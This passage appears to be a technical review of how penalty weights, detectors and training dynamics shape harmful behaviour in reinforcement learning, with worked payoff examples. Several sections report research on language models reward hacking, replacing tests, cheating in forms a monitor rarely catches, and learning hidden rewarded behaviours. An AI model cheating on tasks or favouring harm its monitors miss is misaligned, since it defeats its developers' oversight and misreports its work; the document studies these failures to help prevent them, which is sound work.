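Real agents take time to find the best strategy after the multiplier changes. Suppose the agent in the table responds five rounds late. The multiplier then keeps climbing after it passes 3, to 6.5 or more, and takes more than a dozen rounds to come down again. The agent causes harm for eight rounds in a row, then acts safely for about nineteen. The average is still 0.3, but the swings are much longer. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs, the multiplier passed its tipping point about 8,000 training episodes before the policy switched.

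In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced these swings to the update rule. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising as long as harm exceeds the limit, even if harm is already falling fast. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to overshoot. The multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the harm does.

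Their remedy comes from PID control, a common method in industrial machinery, which adds two terms to the accumulated total. The proportional term responds at once to the current excess over the limit. The derivative term responds to a rise in harm, so it can raise the weight before the agent reaches the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons, adding these terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

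The later paper *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds two more elements. Its algorithm, which uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), starts with a target equal to the agent's current harm and lowers it smoothly to the final limit. It also keeps a running estimate of how far harm is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or the agent's own learning, and corrects for this.

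They measured oscillation by the share of training in which harm exceeded the limit and by the average size of the excess. These are their results for two simulated driving tasks with the training algorithm TRPO.

| Task and method | Share of training over the limit | Average excess | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box, plain update | 55% | 10.5 | 31.0 |
| Pushing a box, PID | 45% | 7.3 | 25.8 |
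| Pushing a box, ADRC | 29% | 3.4 | 20.5 |
| Reaching a goal, plain update | 64% | 22.9 | 43.7 |
| Reaching a goal, PID | 49% | 11.7 | 30.9 |
| Reaching a goal, ADRC | 34% | 6.2 | 22.0 |

The improvement depends on the training algorithm. With TD3, another algorithm, the share of training spent over the limit on the goal-reaching task fell only from 75 per cent with the plain update to 71 per cent with ADRC. Even in the best row of the table, the share was more than a quarter. Some of this may be unavoidable, since the exact agent in the ten-round example exceeds its limit in 30 per cent of rounds although its average is perfect.

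Violations can also persist after learning has levelled off. In a swimming task, Zhang and colleagues' final TRPO policies exceeded the limit 38 per cent of the time with PID and 12 per cent with ADRC.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses the lag differently, by keeping the slow multiplier and adding a temporary correction to the policy update whenever harm is over the limit. The correction is weaker where a small change to the network changes harm a great deal, because a full-strength correction there could overshoot.

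They compared it with 11 other methods on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The robots earn reward for moving forward or reaching goals, and incur a cost, the benchmark's measure of harm, for going too fast or entering unsafe areas. The cost limit was 25 per episode. The table gives the final return on five of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | Plain update | PID | CSPO |
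|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (walking) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Hopper (hopping) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |

CSPO kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks and had the highest return of any method within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, though, three older methods had returns over a third higher than CSPO's and also stayed within the limit. The PID results are a bigger problem for anyone choosing a default method. Compared with the plain update, PID control more than doubled the return on Hopper but reduced it by more than two thirds on both navigation tasks shown.

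Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long the agent took to get back under the limit after a violation. On a simulated humanoid, CSPO took 2.3 training epochs where harm responded weakly to changes in the network and 6.2 where it responded strongly. The caution that prevents overshooting also slows recovery where harm is most sensitive to small changes.

The multiplier also responds in an all-or-nothing way. For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ, so the λ that minimises it is zero if harm is below the limit and the largest permitted value if harm is above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and replace it with a smoother one. Their agents met the average cost limit in all six settings of a vision-based benchmark, and beat a human baseline on both reward and cost in several.

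Damping can remove the overshoot caused by delay. But an exact optimiser still has only two behaviours, one on each side of λ = 3, and damping can't make it hold a mixture of them. Smooth training curves therefore depend partly on the trained policy being imperfect or somewhat random.

### Return and harm at fixed multipliers

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how well a fixed weight would have done instead. On each of four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, they trained agents at 25 fixed multipliers, with ten runs per multiplier, and plotted average return and cost against the multiplier. The best fixed value, where the cost curve crosses the limit of 25, differed between tasks, with no pattern that would help a developer guess it. Values well above it reduced return.

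An expanded version of the study covers eight tasks. In all of them, average cost fell as the multiplier rose, in line with the proof that a heavier penalty can't increase the penalised harm. Return also fell, except for slight rises over small ranges of the multiplier in two tasks, which Spoor and colleagues suspect are artefacts of smoothing noisy results. The expanded study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours, so few developers will make such a map for their own task.

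The plotted curves slope gradually, but this is weak evidence against jumps, because the smoothed average of ten runs would also slope if each run switched abruptly at a slightly different weight. The spread between runs at the chosen multiplier is more informative. On the Ant task, a fixed multiplier chosen to give a cost of 25 produced an average cost of 0.5 and an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 in the return. Both automatic updates produced returns above 3,300, at average costs of 19 and 28. On one navigation task, the fixed multiplier gave a cost of 4.75 instead of 25. A weight on a steep part of the curve would produce results like these, because small random differences in training would change the outcome of each run, but unstable training could also explain them.

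In the original four tasks, the plain automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two and beat it on the other two. In theory, it should have no advantage, since the best fixed multiplier should already be optimal. Spoor and colleagues attribute the advantage to differences in how learning proceeds. An agent whose multiplier starts near zero can learn the task first and face the full penalty later.

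In the experiments, PID control reduced oscillation but needed careful tuning and didn't consistently do better overall. The expanded study included only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, so it provides little evidence of what a well-tuned controller could achieve.

### Penalising only the excess

An ordinary penalty charges for every unit of harm. An exact penalty charges only for harm above the limit, so the agent maximises

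T(π) − κ × max(0, H(π) − d)

In the two-strategy example, an agent that chooses harm in a fraction p of episodes scores 7 + 3p as long as p is at most 0.3. Beyond that, each further unit of harm adds 3 to the score and subtracts κ. The best choice is therefore p = 1 if κ is below 3, and exactly p = 0.3 for any κ above 3. A fixed weight can select the mixture here because the penalty has a kink at the limit. With the partly harmful strategy added, κ has to exceed 4 to select the mixture.

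*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the algorithm P3O, proves more generally that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The example shows that κ should strictly exceed it, since at κ = 3 every p from 0.3 to 1 ties. A squared penalty doesn't have this property. If the agent loses (c/2) × (p − 0.3)² for exceeding the limit, it chooses p = 0.3 + 3/c, which is 0.6 for c = 10 and 0.33 for c = 100, and stays above 0.3 for any finite c.

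The developer still needs a value for κ without knowing the multiplier. A known safe policy provides one. Suppose that the policy earns T₀ and stays below the limit by a margin s. At the correct multiplier its L is T₀ + λs, which can't exceed the best reward within the limit. The multiplier is therefore at most

(best possible reward − T₀)/s

If no strategy can earn more than 20 per episode, and the safe one earns 7 with a margin of 0.3, any κ above about 43 is enough. Unlike the bound of 13 in the previous section, this one holds even if strategies can cause arbitrarily small amounts of harm.

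A large κ causes problems in training because the algorithm has to estimate H from a sample of episodes, and κ multiplies the error. With 20 episodes and a true harm rate of 0.3, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1, so with κ = 43, a penalty of several points can appear or vanish by chance. Belouadah and colleagues make the same criticism of P3O. In their Hopper test, P3O earned 1,255 within the limit, about twice as much as the plain multiplier and a quarter less than CSPO.

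A finite κ may also not exist when limits apply to individual states. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) notes that the multiplier for a critically dangerous state can tend to infinity. If a car can no longer stop in time, for example, no action keeps expected harm within a strict limit, so no penalty weight is high enough to enforce it.

### Limits close to zero

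A developer who wants no harm at all might set d = 0. Slater's condition then fails, because no policy can cause less than zero harm. In the running example this causes no problem, because every multiplier above the tipping point gives the safe strategy. But since harm can't fall below d, the update rule can raise the multiplier but never lower it.

This matters when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the safe strategy causes 0.1 units of harm by accident, and the agent can also stand still, which earns no reward and causes no harm. With a harm limit of zero, each round of the safe strategy raises the multiplier a little, until it passes 70 and the agent stands still instead.

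A small positive limit can have nearly the same effect. With a limit of 0.11, the agent works in every episode, using the safe strategy in nearly 99 per cent of them, and the multiplier is about 3.3. With a limit of 0.09, the agent has to stand still in a tenth of its episodes, and the multiplier is 70. The behaviour changes only modestly, but the weight increases 21-fold, and so does the influence of every error in measuring harm. A developer should therefore find out the least harm a competent agent can cause before choosing a limit near that level.

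Many implementations cap the multiplier to prevent runaway growth. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets its cap at the largest value up to which the agent keeps more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. In one driving task none of the eight qualified, so the paper used the lowest. A cap protects task performance, but if the correct multiplier is higher than the cap, the agent will exceed the constraint's limit indefinitely.

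### Rare and severe harm

A limit on average harm lets the agent cause harm up to that limit, in whatever form earns the most reward. Suppose it finds a strategy that earns 9.5 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 200 units of harm. Its average harm is 0.2, within the limit of 0.3. The best policy now uses this strategy in seven episodes out of eight and the original harmful strategy in the eighth, earning about 9.56. Rare, severe harm has mostly replaced frequent, minor harm. The multiplier still falls from 4 to 0.625, because the limit has become easier to meet.

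Measurement makes this worse, because an evaluation of 128 episodes would miss the 1-in-1,000 event about 88 per cent of the time. The measured harm from the strategy would usually be zero, and the update would lower the weight. After a single accident, the measured excess would be huge. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast testing, a policy counts as safe if its cost averages less than 25 over 128 episodes. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in three of those episodes and zero in the rest would pass, with an average of 23.4.

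The developer can instead limit the harm expected from each state onwards, so that safe stretches elsewhere can't offset a dangerous one. This requires a multiplier for every state, which a second neural network has to supply. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that such a network amplifies the usual oscillations, because changing the multiplier for one state also changes it for others, and proposes a way to stabilise the training. These limits still average over chance outcomes, though, so they would permit a small enough probability of disaster in every state.

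A separate limit on the probability of severe harm, with its own multiplier, addresses the problem more directly. If the limit allows severe accidents in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes, the agent can use the new strategy in no more than a tenth of episodes. But measuring a rate that low by ordinary sampling takes on the order of 100,000 episodes for each policy, and the policy changes with every update.

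## When the penalty depends on a detector

The weights calculated so far assume that the penalty applies every time the agent causes harm. In practice, it applies when a detector flags an episode, and detectors make mistakes. The detector may be a set of rules, a second language model that reads the agent's work, or a probe (a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity). Let d be the probability that the detector flags a harmful episode (not a limit on harm), and f the probability that it flags a harmless one.

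In the running example, the harmful strategy earns 10 and pays the penalty in a fraction d of episodes, so it returns 10 − dw. The safe strategy returns 7 − fw. The two are equal at

w* = 3/(d − f)

With no false alarms this is 3/d.

| d | f | Tipping point w* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

A weight of 4 is enough when the detector catches everything, but not when it catches 60 per cent. False alarms raise the tipping point further because they lower the safe strategy's return. When d equals f, the penalty lowers both returns by the same amount, so the harmful strategy stays 3 points ahead at every weight. The table also shows that, with f = 0.1, a developer who estimates d as 0.25 when it is actually 0.15 needs three times the weight they calculated.

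Statisticians call the difference d − f Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study it for graders that sometimes err when marking a language model's answers right or wrong. In their analysis, the model improves if the grader accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and gets worse if the reverse is true. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately noisy grading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, also describes the training signal as scaled by this difference. For Rad and colleagues, noise only slows learning as long as d is greater than f. With a penalty, noise can also change the outcome in that range, because the weakened penalty still has to outweigh the 3 points gained from harm.

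### False alarms limit how high the penalty can go

False alarms penalise the safe strategy, as accidental harm did in the earlier example. If standing still never triggers the detector, it becomes the best choice once w exceeds 7/f, which is 70 with f = 0.1. With d = 0.6, the safe strategy is best for weights from 6 to 70, but with d = 0.15 it is best only from 60 to 70. At d = 0.14 the tipping point would be 75, so no weight makes the safe strategy the best one. In this example such a weight exists only if d/f is greater than 10/7, the ratio of the two task rewards, so a detector that is only slightly better than chance isn't enough.

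Developers can usually trade missed harm against false alarms by changing the threshold score at which the detector raises a flag. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. Code that passed earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for compiling, so cheating was worth 3.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 per cent of the time when cheating became established, so they were worth 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55. The gain from cheating is therefore 1.95, and the tipping point is 1.95/(d − f). The table applies this formula to the rates they measured for one probe at three thresholds.

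| Threshold | d | f | Tipping point | Return of honest work there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.13 | 0.008 | 16.0 | 1.42 |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.096 | 4.7 | 1.10 |
| Loose | 0.88 | 0.397 | 4.0 | −0.05 |

The loose threshold needs the smallest penalty, but it flags two honest answers in five, so honest work earns about zero reward.

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points. Light penalties and strict thresholds did not reduce cheating, and most runs still learned to cheat at 3 points with the medium threshold. Heavier penalties and looser thresholds worked better, which fits the calculation. But when they made the heaviest penalty proportional to the probe's score, in 40 per cent of runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

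They also tested artificial detectors, which gave the correct verdict except for errors introduced at random. With a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, the tipping point is 2.4, so a penalty of 3 should be enough, because cheating then returns 0.8 and honest work about 1.25. At 70 per cent accuracy the tipping point is 4.9, and at 50 per cent there is none. More accurate detectors did lead to less cheating, but real detectors did worse than artificial ones of the same or lower accuracy because their mistakes were not random. Penalising detected harm can favour harm that the detector catches less often, as in the earlier example of the monitored coding agent, so the harm rate needs to be measured independently.

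An alternative is to drop flagged answers from training without penalising them, but any cheating the detector misses still scores above the average of the remaining answers, so training still reinforces it. Wong and colleagues found that some runs with this method learned to cheat.

### Tasks that the agent believes it cannot solve

The gain from cheating depends on what the agent could earn honestly, and on an impossible task that is nothing. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, builds a payoff model around this point. Completing a task is worth 1, and the agent chooses between four actions:

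- It can work honestly, which costs 0.05 in effort on a solvable task. On an impossible task it gives up, at no cost.
- It can cheat openly at a cost of 0.01. The monitor catches this 90 per cent of the time.
- It can cheat in a form that the monitor catches only 10 per cent of the time, at a cost of 0.03.
- It can report that the task cannot be done.

These values are illustrative and do not come from data. They give the following expected payoffs under four policies that a developer might adopt.

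| Action | No response | Caught cheating loses its reward | No cheating earns reward | Caught cheating loses its reward, and reports earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Rarely caught cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
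| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

(The last entry is 0.8 because the developer checks one report in five and pays nothing for false ones.)

If the agent gets no reward when it is caught cheating, honest work is its best choice on a task it knows it can solve, earning 0.95 compared with 0.87 for cheating that is rarely caught. On an impossible task, that kind of cheating still earns 0.87, while giving up earns nothing. Withholding the reward would make giving up the better choice only if the monitor caught more than 97 per cent of such cheating.

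Most tasks fall between these extremes, because the agent isn't sure whether they are possible. If it puts the chance that a task is impossible at b, honest work has an expected reward of 0.95 × (1 − b). Once b exceeds about 0.08, this is less than the 0.87 expected from cheating.

The developer can add a fine on top of the lost reward. On an impossible task, the fine deters rarely caught cheating only if

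fine × (d − f) > 0.87

where d is the monitor's 10 per cent detection rate for that kind of cheating. This is the formula from the running example with a gain of 0.87 in place of 3. The fine must exceed 8.7 times the task reward if the monitor never raises a false alarm, and 17.4 times if f is 0.05. If f is 0.1 or more, no fine works. With no false alarms, an agent with a doubt of 0.5 needs a fine of about 4, and one with a doubt of 0.25 about 1.6.

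Better detection sharply reduces the fine needed to deter cheating. If the monitor caught half of the cheating it now rarely catches, a fine of 0.94 would be enough on an impossible task. But the developer can't work out the detection rate from the monitor's flags alone, because the monitor doesn't flag the cheating it misses.

Tasks that look impossible are not rare. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Hochberg notes that 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

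The payoff comparisons are exact within the model, but Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether they apply to training language models. Some evidence is more encouraging than the example. Hochberg reanalysed coding models from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a project by Taufeeque and colleagues, and counted those that passed a visible test much more often than the full set of tests. They made up 21 of 29 runs with no penalty, 46 of 86 at a penalty of 1, 31 of 90 at 3, and 13 of 90 at 10. Heavier penalties went with better behaviour in these runs, although a large gap between test results doesn't prove cheating.

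### Removing the reward, or paying for honest reports

If cheating earns nothing, its payoff is negative whether or not the monitor notices. The detection rate then no longer matters, and honest work or giving up is better at every level of doubt. A developer can remove the reward for cheating by, for example, repairing the test that the cheating exploited. Where possible, this is clearly better than a penalty. However, the model's agents gave up cheating slowly, because each attempt lowered their payoff only slightly.

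In the running example, if the developer repairs the flaw that gives the harmful strategy its extra 3 points, both strategies earn 7. Any positive penalty then makes the harmless strategy score higher, as long as d is greater than f.

Developers have to find a flaw before they can remove the reward for exploiting it. Hochberg points out that they repair the flaws their monitors reveal, so policies are still rewarded for exploiting the others. Developers also can't remove the reward when harm accompanies real success. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while delivering a parcel, the developer can't respond by no longer rewarding deliveries.

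Rewarding honest reports gives the agent a better option on an impossible task. In the example, this reward has to exceed 0.87, which is nearly the full reward for solving a task. The penalty is still needed, because without it open cheating earns 0.99.

A large reward for reporting tasks as impossible gives the agent a reason to report solvable ones too, so the developer has to check some reports, and the right share is hard to set. If the developer checks 20 per cent of reports, cheating is still the best choice for an agent whose doubt about a task is between 0.08 and 0.35. At 14 per cent, cheating is no longer the best choice at any level of doubt, but the agent reports every task it has more than a slight doubt about, including many it could have solved. Below 5 per cent, it reports even tasks it knows it can solve.

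In Hochberg's simulations of a small neural network, the results depended on when the reward for reporting began. When it began at the same time as the penalty, 50 of 100 runs were still cheating on impossible tasks after 8,000 updates. When the reward was in place from the start, 98 of 100 runs ended up reporting.

### Penalty strength in a trained coding model

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how penalties of different strengths affect a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had three turns to solve each programming problem and saw test results in between. It could not edit the tests, but it was told in its prompt that printing the expected outputs for the example inputs counted as success. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9 per cent of attempts. The experiment therefore tests how penalties affect a model that cheats, and gives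 little evidence of how often models cheat unprompted.

The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus w times a detector's score between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues compared two probes. Their own, HackTrace, reads the model's internal activity as it writes code, while a self-report probe reads it after a question about whether the model responded truthfully. A separate language model judged which passing solutions were cheating, so the measure of cheating does not depend on either probe. In some runs, some of the training problems had faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass. The table gives the share of passing solutions that cheated on 60 new problems, with the share of all attempts that passed honestly in brackets.

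| Weight | Faulty tests in training | HackTrace | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 81.6% (8.2%) | 81.6% (8.2%) |
| 0.5 | yes | 81.3% (9.5%) | 52.5% (17.3%) |
| 1 | yes | 29.8% (23.1%) | 38.8% (20.7%) |
| 10 | yes | 2.7% (27.4%) | 4.4% (28.5%) |
| 0 | no | 85.1% (8.3%) | 85.1% (8.3%) |
| 2 | no | 2.4% (28.7%) | 15.5% (29.2%) |
| 10 | no | 4.7% (28.7%) | 3.8% (26.7%) |

Without a penalty, cheating made up 82 to 91 per cent of passing solutions across all settings. With HackTrace at a weight of 2 or 10, that share fell to between 1 and 5 per cent, and honest passes rose to between 27 and 32 per cent of attempts, over three times the rate without a penalty. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a weight of 10 similarly reduced cheating from 96 to 4 per cent.

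The probes' scores can be used to estimate the tipping point, the weight at which cheating and failing earn the same reward. At a weight of 0.5, HackTrace scored cheating passes 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16 on average. If the model can't solve a problem, cheating earns 1 − 0.88w and failing earns −0.16w, which are equal at w ≈ 1.4. The self-report probe scored cheating passes only 0.69, which puts its tipping point at about 1.9. The weights of 0.5 and 1 are below both tipping points, and 2 and 10 are above both. A weight of 2 is only slightly above the self-report probe's tipping point, which may be why more cheating remained with that probe, though with eight runs each the difference could be chance.

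A smaller penalty is enough to discourage cheating on problems that the model sometimes solves. Based on HackTrace's scores, at a weight of 0.5 cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work on any problem that the model solves honestly less than about 60 per cent of the time. At a weight of 1, the threshold is about 15 per cent. A single weight can therefore be above the tipping point for easy problems and below it for hard ones, which would produce a partial reduction like the one at w = 1.

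The calculation doesn't explain why HackTrace, at a weight of 0.5, left more cheating than the self-report probe despite penalising it more heavily. Jiang and colleagues have no explanation either. When they continued training at a weight of 1, the HackTrace runs stopped cheating on the new problems altogether, while the self-report runs still cheated in about half of their passes.

False alarms did their damage at the highest weight, w = 10. Late in the 120-step runs without faulty tests, the self-report probe deducted an average of 2 points from honest passing solutions, twice the reward for a pass. HackTrace deducted 0.05. When training continued to 360 steps, honest passes under the self-report penalty fell from 18.5 to 2.2 per cent of attempts, and 90 per cent of submissions were empty. Penalising only scores above 0.5 preserved more honest work, but about 5 per cent of passing solutions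 late in training involved cheating. At the same weight, a self-report probe fitted on more complete labels avoided the collapse, with honest passes at 26 per cent and almost no cheating.

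## What training adds to the calculation

The tipping points calculated so far are for an agent that always finds the policy with the highest reward. A trained agent starts from some earlier behaviour, moves away from it in small steps and stops when the developer ends the run. Each of these can shift the reward weight at which its behaviour switches.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers who train language models often subtract a second penalty, for moving away from the model's behaviour before training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. The model then maximises

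expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β is the KL coefficient. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose that harmful answers earn a gain of g over safe ones before the penalty, and g − w after it. Dividing the total probability of the harmful answers by that of the safe ones gives the odds of harm, and taking logarithms gives

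log-odds of harm = starting log-odds + (g − w)/β

This example uses a gain of 1, β = 0.1 and starting odds of 0.01, or one harmful answer for every hundred safe ones. Without the KL penalty, an exact optimiser would switch from always harmful to never harmful at w = 1.

| w | Odds of harm | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 99.5% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.54 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 17% |
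| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.46 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The switch from harmful to harmless behaviour is now gradual rather than abrupt. Harmful and harmless answers are equally likely at w = 0.54, well below the old tipping point, but holding the odds of harm to 1 in 10,000 takes a weight of 1.46. Between 0.54 and 1, harmful answers are a minority, but training has still made them more common than they were before. A developer who only checks that most answers are safe could easily miss this increase.

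The weight needed for any target is

w = g + β × ln(starting odds / target odds)

| β | Even odds at | 1 in 10,000 at | Change in w that takes harm from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| 1 | never, for positive w | 5.6 | 4.4 |

With a small β, the model behaves almost like an exact optimiser. With β = 1, harmful behaviour never becomes dominant, because even an unpenalised gain of 1 multiplies its odds by only 2.7. But a large β equally limits everything the developer wants the model to learn, which is a serious drawback of using it to prevent harm.

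The bonus for acting at random works the same way, as if the starting model gave every answer equal probability. If there are a hundred safe answers for each harmful one, the starting odds of a harmful answer are again 0.01. Xu proves that this bonus restores continuity, and the proof also limits how steep the switch can be. With a bonus of strength α, changing the reward by at most ε moves at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 500ε, so a reward change of 0.001 could still move half of the probability.

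Xu also points out that this stability reduces the return. In the KL example, the harmful answer still earns 0.5 more reward at w = 0.5, but the model chooses it only 60 per cent of the time, so it loses an average of 0.2 reward per answer. That loss is welcome because the extra reward would have come from harm. Above the tipping point, however, the model still does some harm that an exact optimiser would avoid.

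Trained networks may also miss this smoothed optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that they tend to when β is small, because a network can easily learn to repeat one correct answer but struggles to reproduce the starting model's whole range of correct answers. If it is right, a model that should cause harm in 10 per cent of its answers to a prompt, according to the formula, may in practice give the same answer every time, harmful or not.

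### Why change is slow near a tie

Even without a KL penalty, a policy needs time to move. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe each training step with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Give every answer a score s of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and let ω be its probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

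change in harm rate = covariance of ω and s

In words, harm becomes more common if the step favours harmful answers over the rest. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same, such as activity inside the network.)

When a share p of answers is harmful, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average ω of harmful answers and that of safe ones. Suppose that each step multiplies an answer's probability by e^(η × reward), then rescales, where η is a small learning rate. The difference is then about η(g − w), so

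change in harm rate ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (g − w)

Under this rule, the probability of harm, p, changes slowly when p is small or when the gain g is close to the weight w. The log-odds of harm rise by η(g − w) at every step. With g = 1, η = 0.1 and starting odds of 0.01, harm reaches even odds after about 46/(1 − w) steps if w is below 1.

| w | Steps to even odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 92 |
| 0.6 | 115 |
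| 0.9 | 461 |
| 0.99 | 4,605 |
| 1 or more | never |

A developer who stops every run at 100 steps would see harm take over only at weights below 0.54 and might conclude that 0.6 is safe, even though harm would take over at that weight within another 15 steps. The 0.54 threshold matches the KL example because stopping after n steps has the same effect here as a KL coefficient of 1/(nη). Longer training removes the effect of stopping early, but not the effect of a KL penalty.

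Ordinary training is likely to start even more slowly than this, because it can reinforce a harmful answer only after sampling one.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, with three runs for each setting, and then measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model. The equation accounted for the change to within 0.016 on average. They acknowledge that it explains changes between two known versions of a model but can't forecast the next version.

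When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, no run learned to follow them. At 50 per cent, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75 and 90 per cent two runs in three did. Doing the arithmetic would have earned more reward at every setting, since a model trained without suggestions reached 99 per cent accuracy. Training therefore led some models to a worse strategy, and among models trained at the same setting, chance determined which ones.

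### How a rare behaviour takes over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that offers hosted AI training, describes experiments on this process in a model with 1 billion parameters. The model wrote short texts, and its reward was

(1 − h) × visible reward + h × hidden reward

where h is the hidden weight. The visible reward measured how well the text met stated requirements, such as avoiding commas. The hidden reward was 1 if the text contained a particular word, and nobody told the model about it. If including the word lowers the visible reward by c, it pays off whenever h/(1 − h) is greater than c. A word that costs nothing is therefore worth including at any positive h.

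In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Prime Intellect rewarded one word at a time and counted the training steps until half of the stories contained that word.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

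For "forgotten" and "midnight", the figures fit a steady rise in log-odds of about 0.23 per step. At that rate, "ocean" should have taken 23 steps and "Tuesday" 28. From "midnight" to "Tuesday" the delays grow much faster than before, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening for words below 1 per cent. Sampling probably explains much of this faster growth. In batches of 128 stories, a word with a frequency of 0.16 per cent appears on average once every five batches, and the model learns nothing about it from the others. The starting shares are also rough, as those for the three rarest words would fit counts of one, two and three in 640 stories.

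"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7 per cent of stories by step 100, and the share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are slow to emerge but never safe. That seems right for frequencies like these, but the experiment doesn't show what happens to behaviours that start at one in a million, and a KL penalty would change the conclusion. With a gain of 1 and β = 0.1, the odds of a behaviour can grow at most 22,000-fold, so one that starts at one in a billion stays below one in 40,000 however long training lasts.

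The difficulty of the visible task also affected the speed. In these runs the hidden word was "silver", and the model had to meet requirements such as writing exactly five sentences.

| Visible reward | How it behaved | Steps until half the texts had the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Only for passing every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| For passing any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
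| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the task was hopeless or trivial. In both cases all texts earn about the same visible reward, so only the hidden reward separates them. On a task of moderate difficulty, much of each update goes toward improving at the task. The word also took over more readily when Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", even though the ban should have discouraged it. This was apparently because the ban made the visible reward harder to raise.

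Each takeover had three phases. The word was almost absent at first, then spread to about half of the texts within roughly 20 steps, and then stayed above half while the differences in hidden reward between texts faded. Those differences were largest within two steps of the halfway point. This is expected from the Price equation, because p(1 − p) peaks when p, the share of texts containing the word, is one half. The reward was the same throughout, although the plotted curve looks like a sudden change of strategy.

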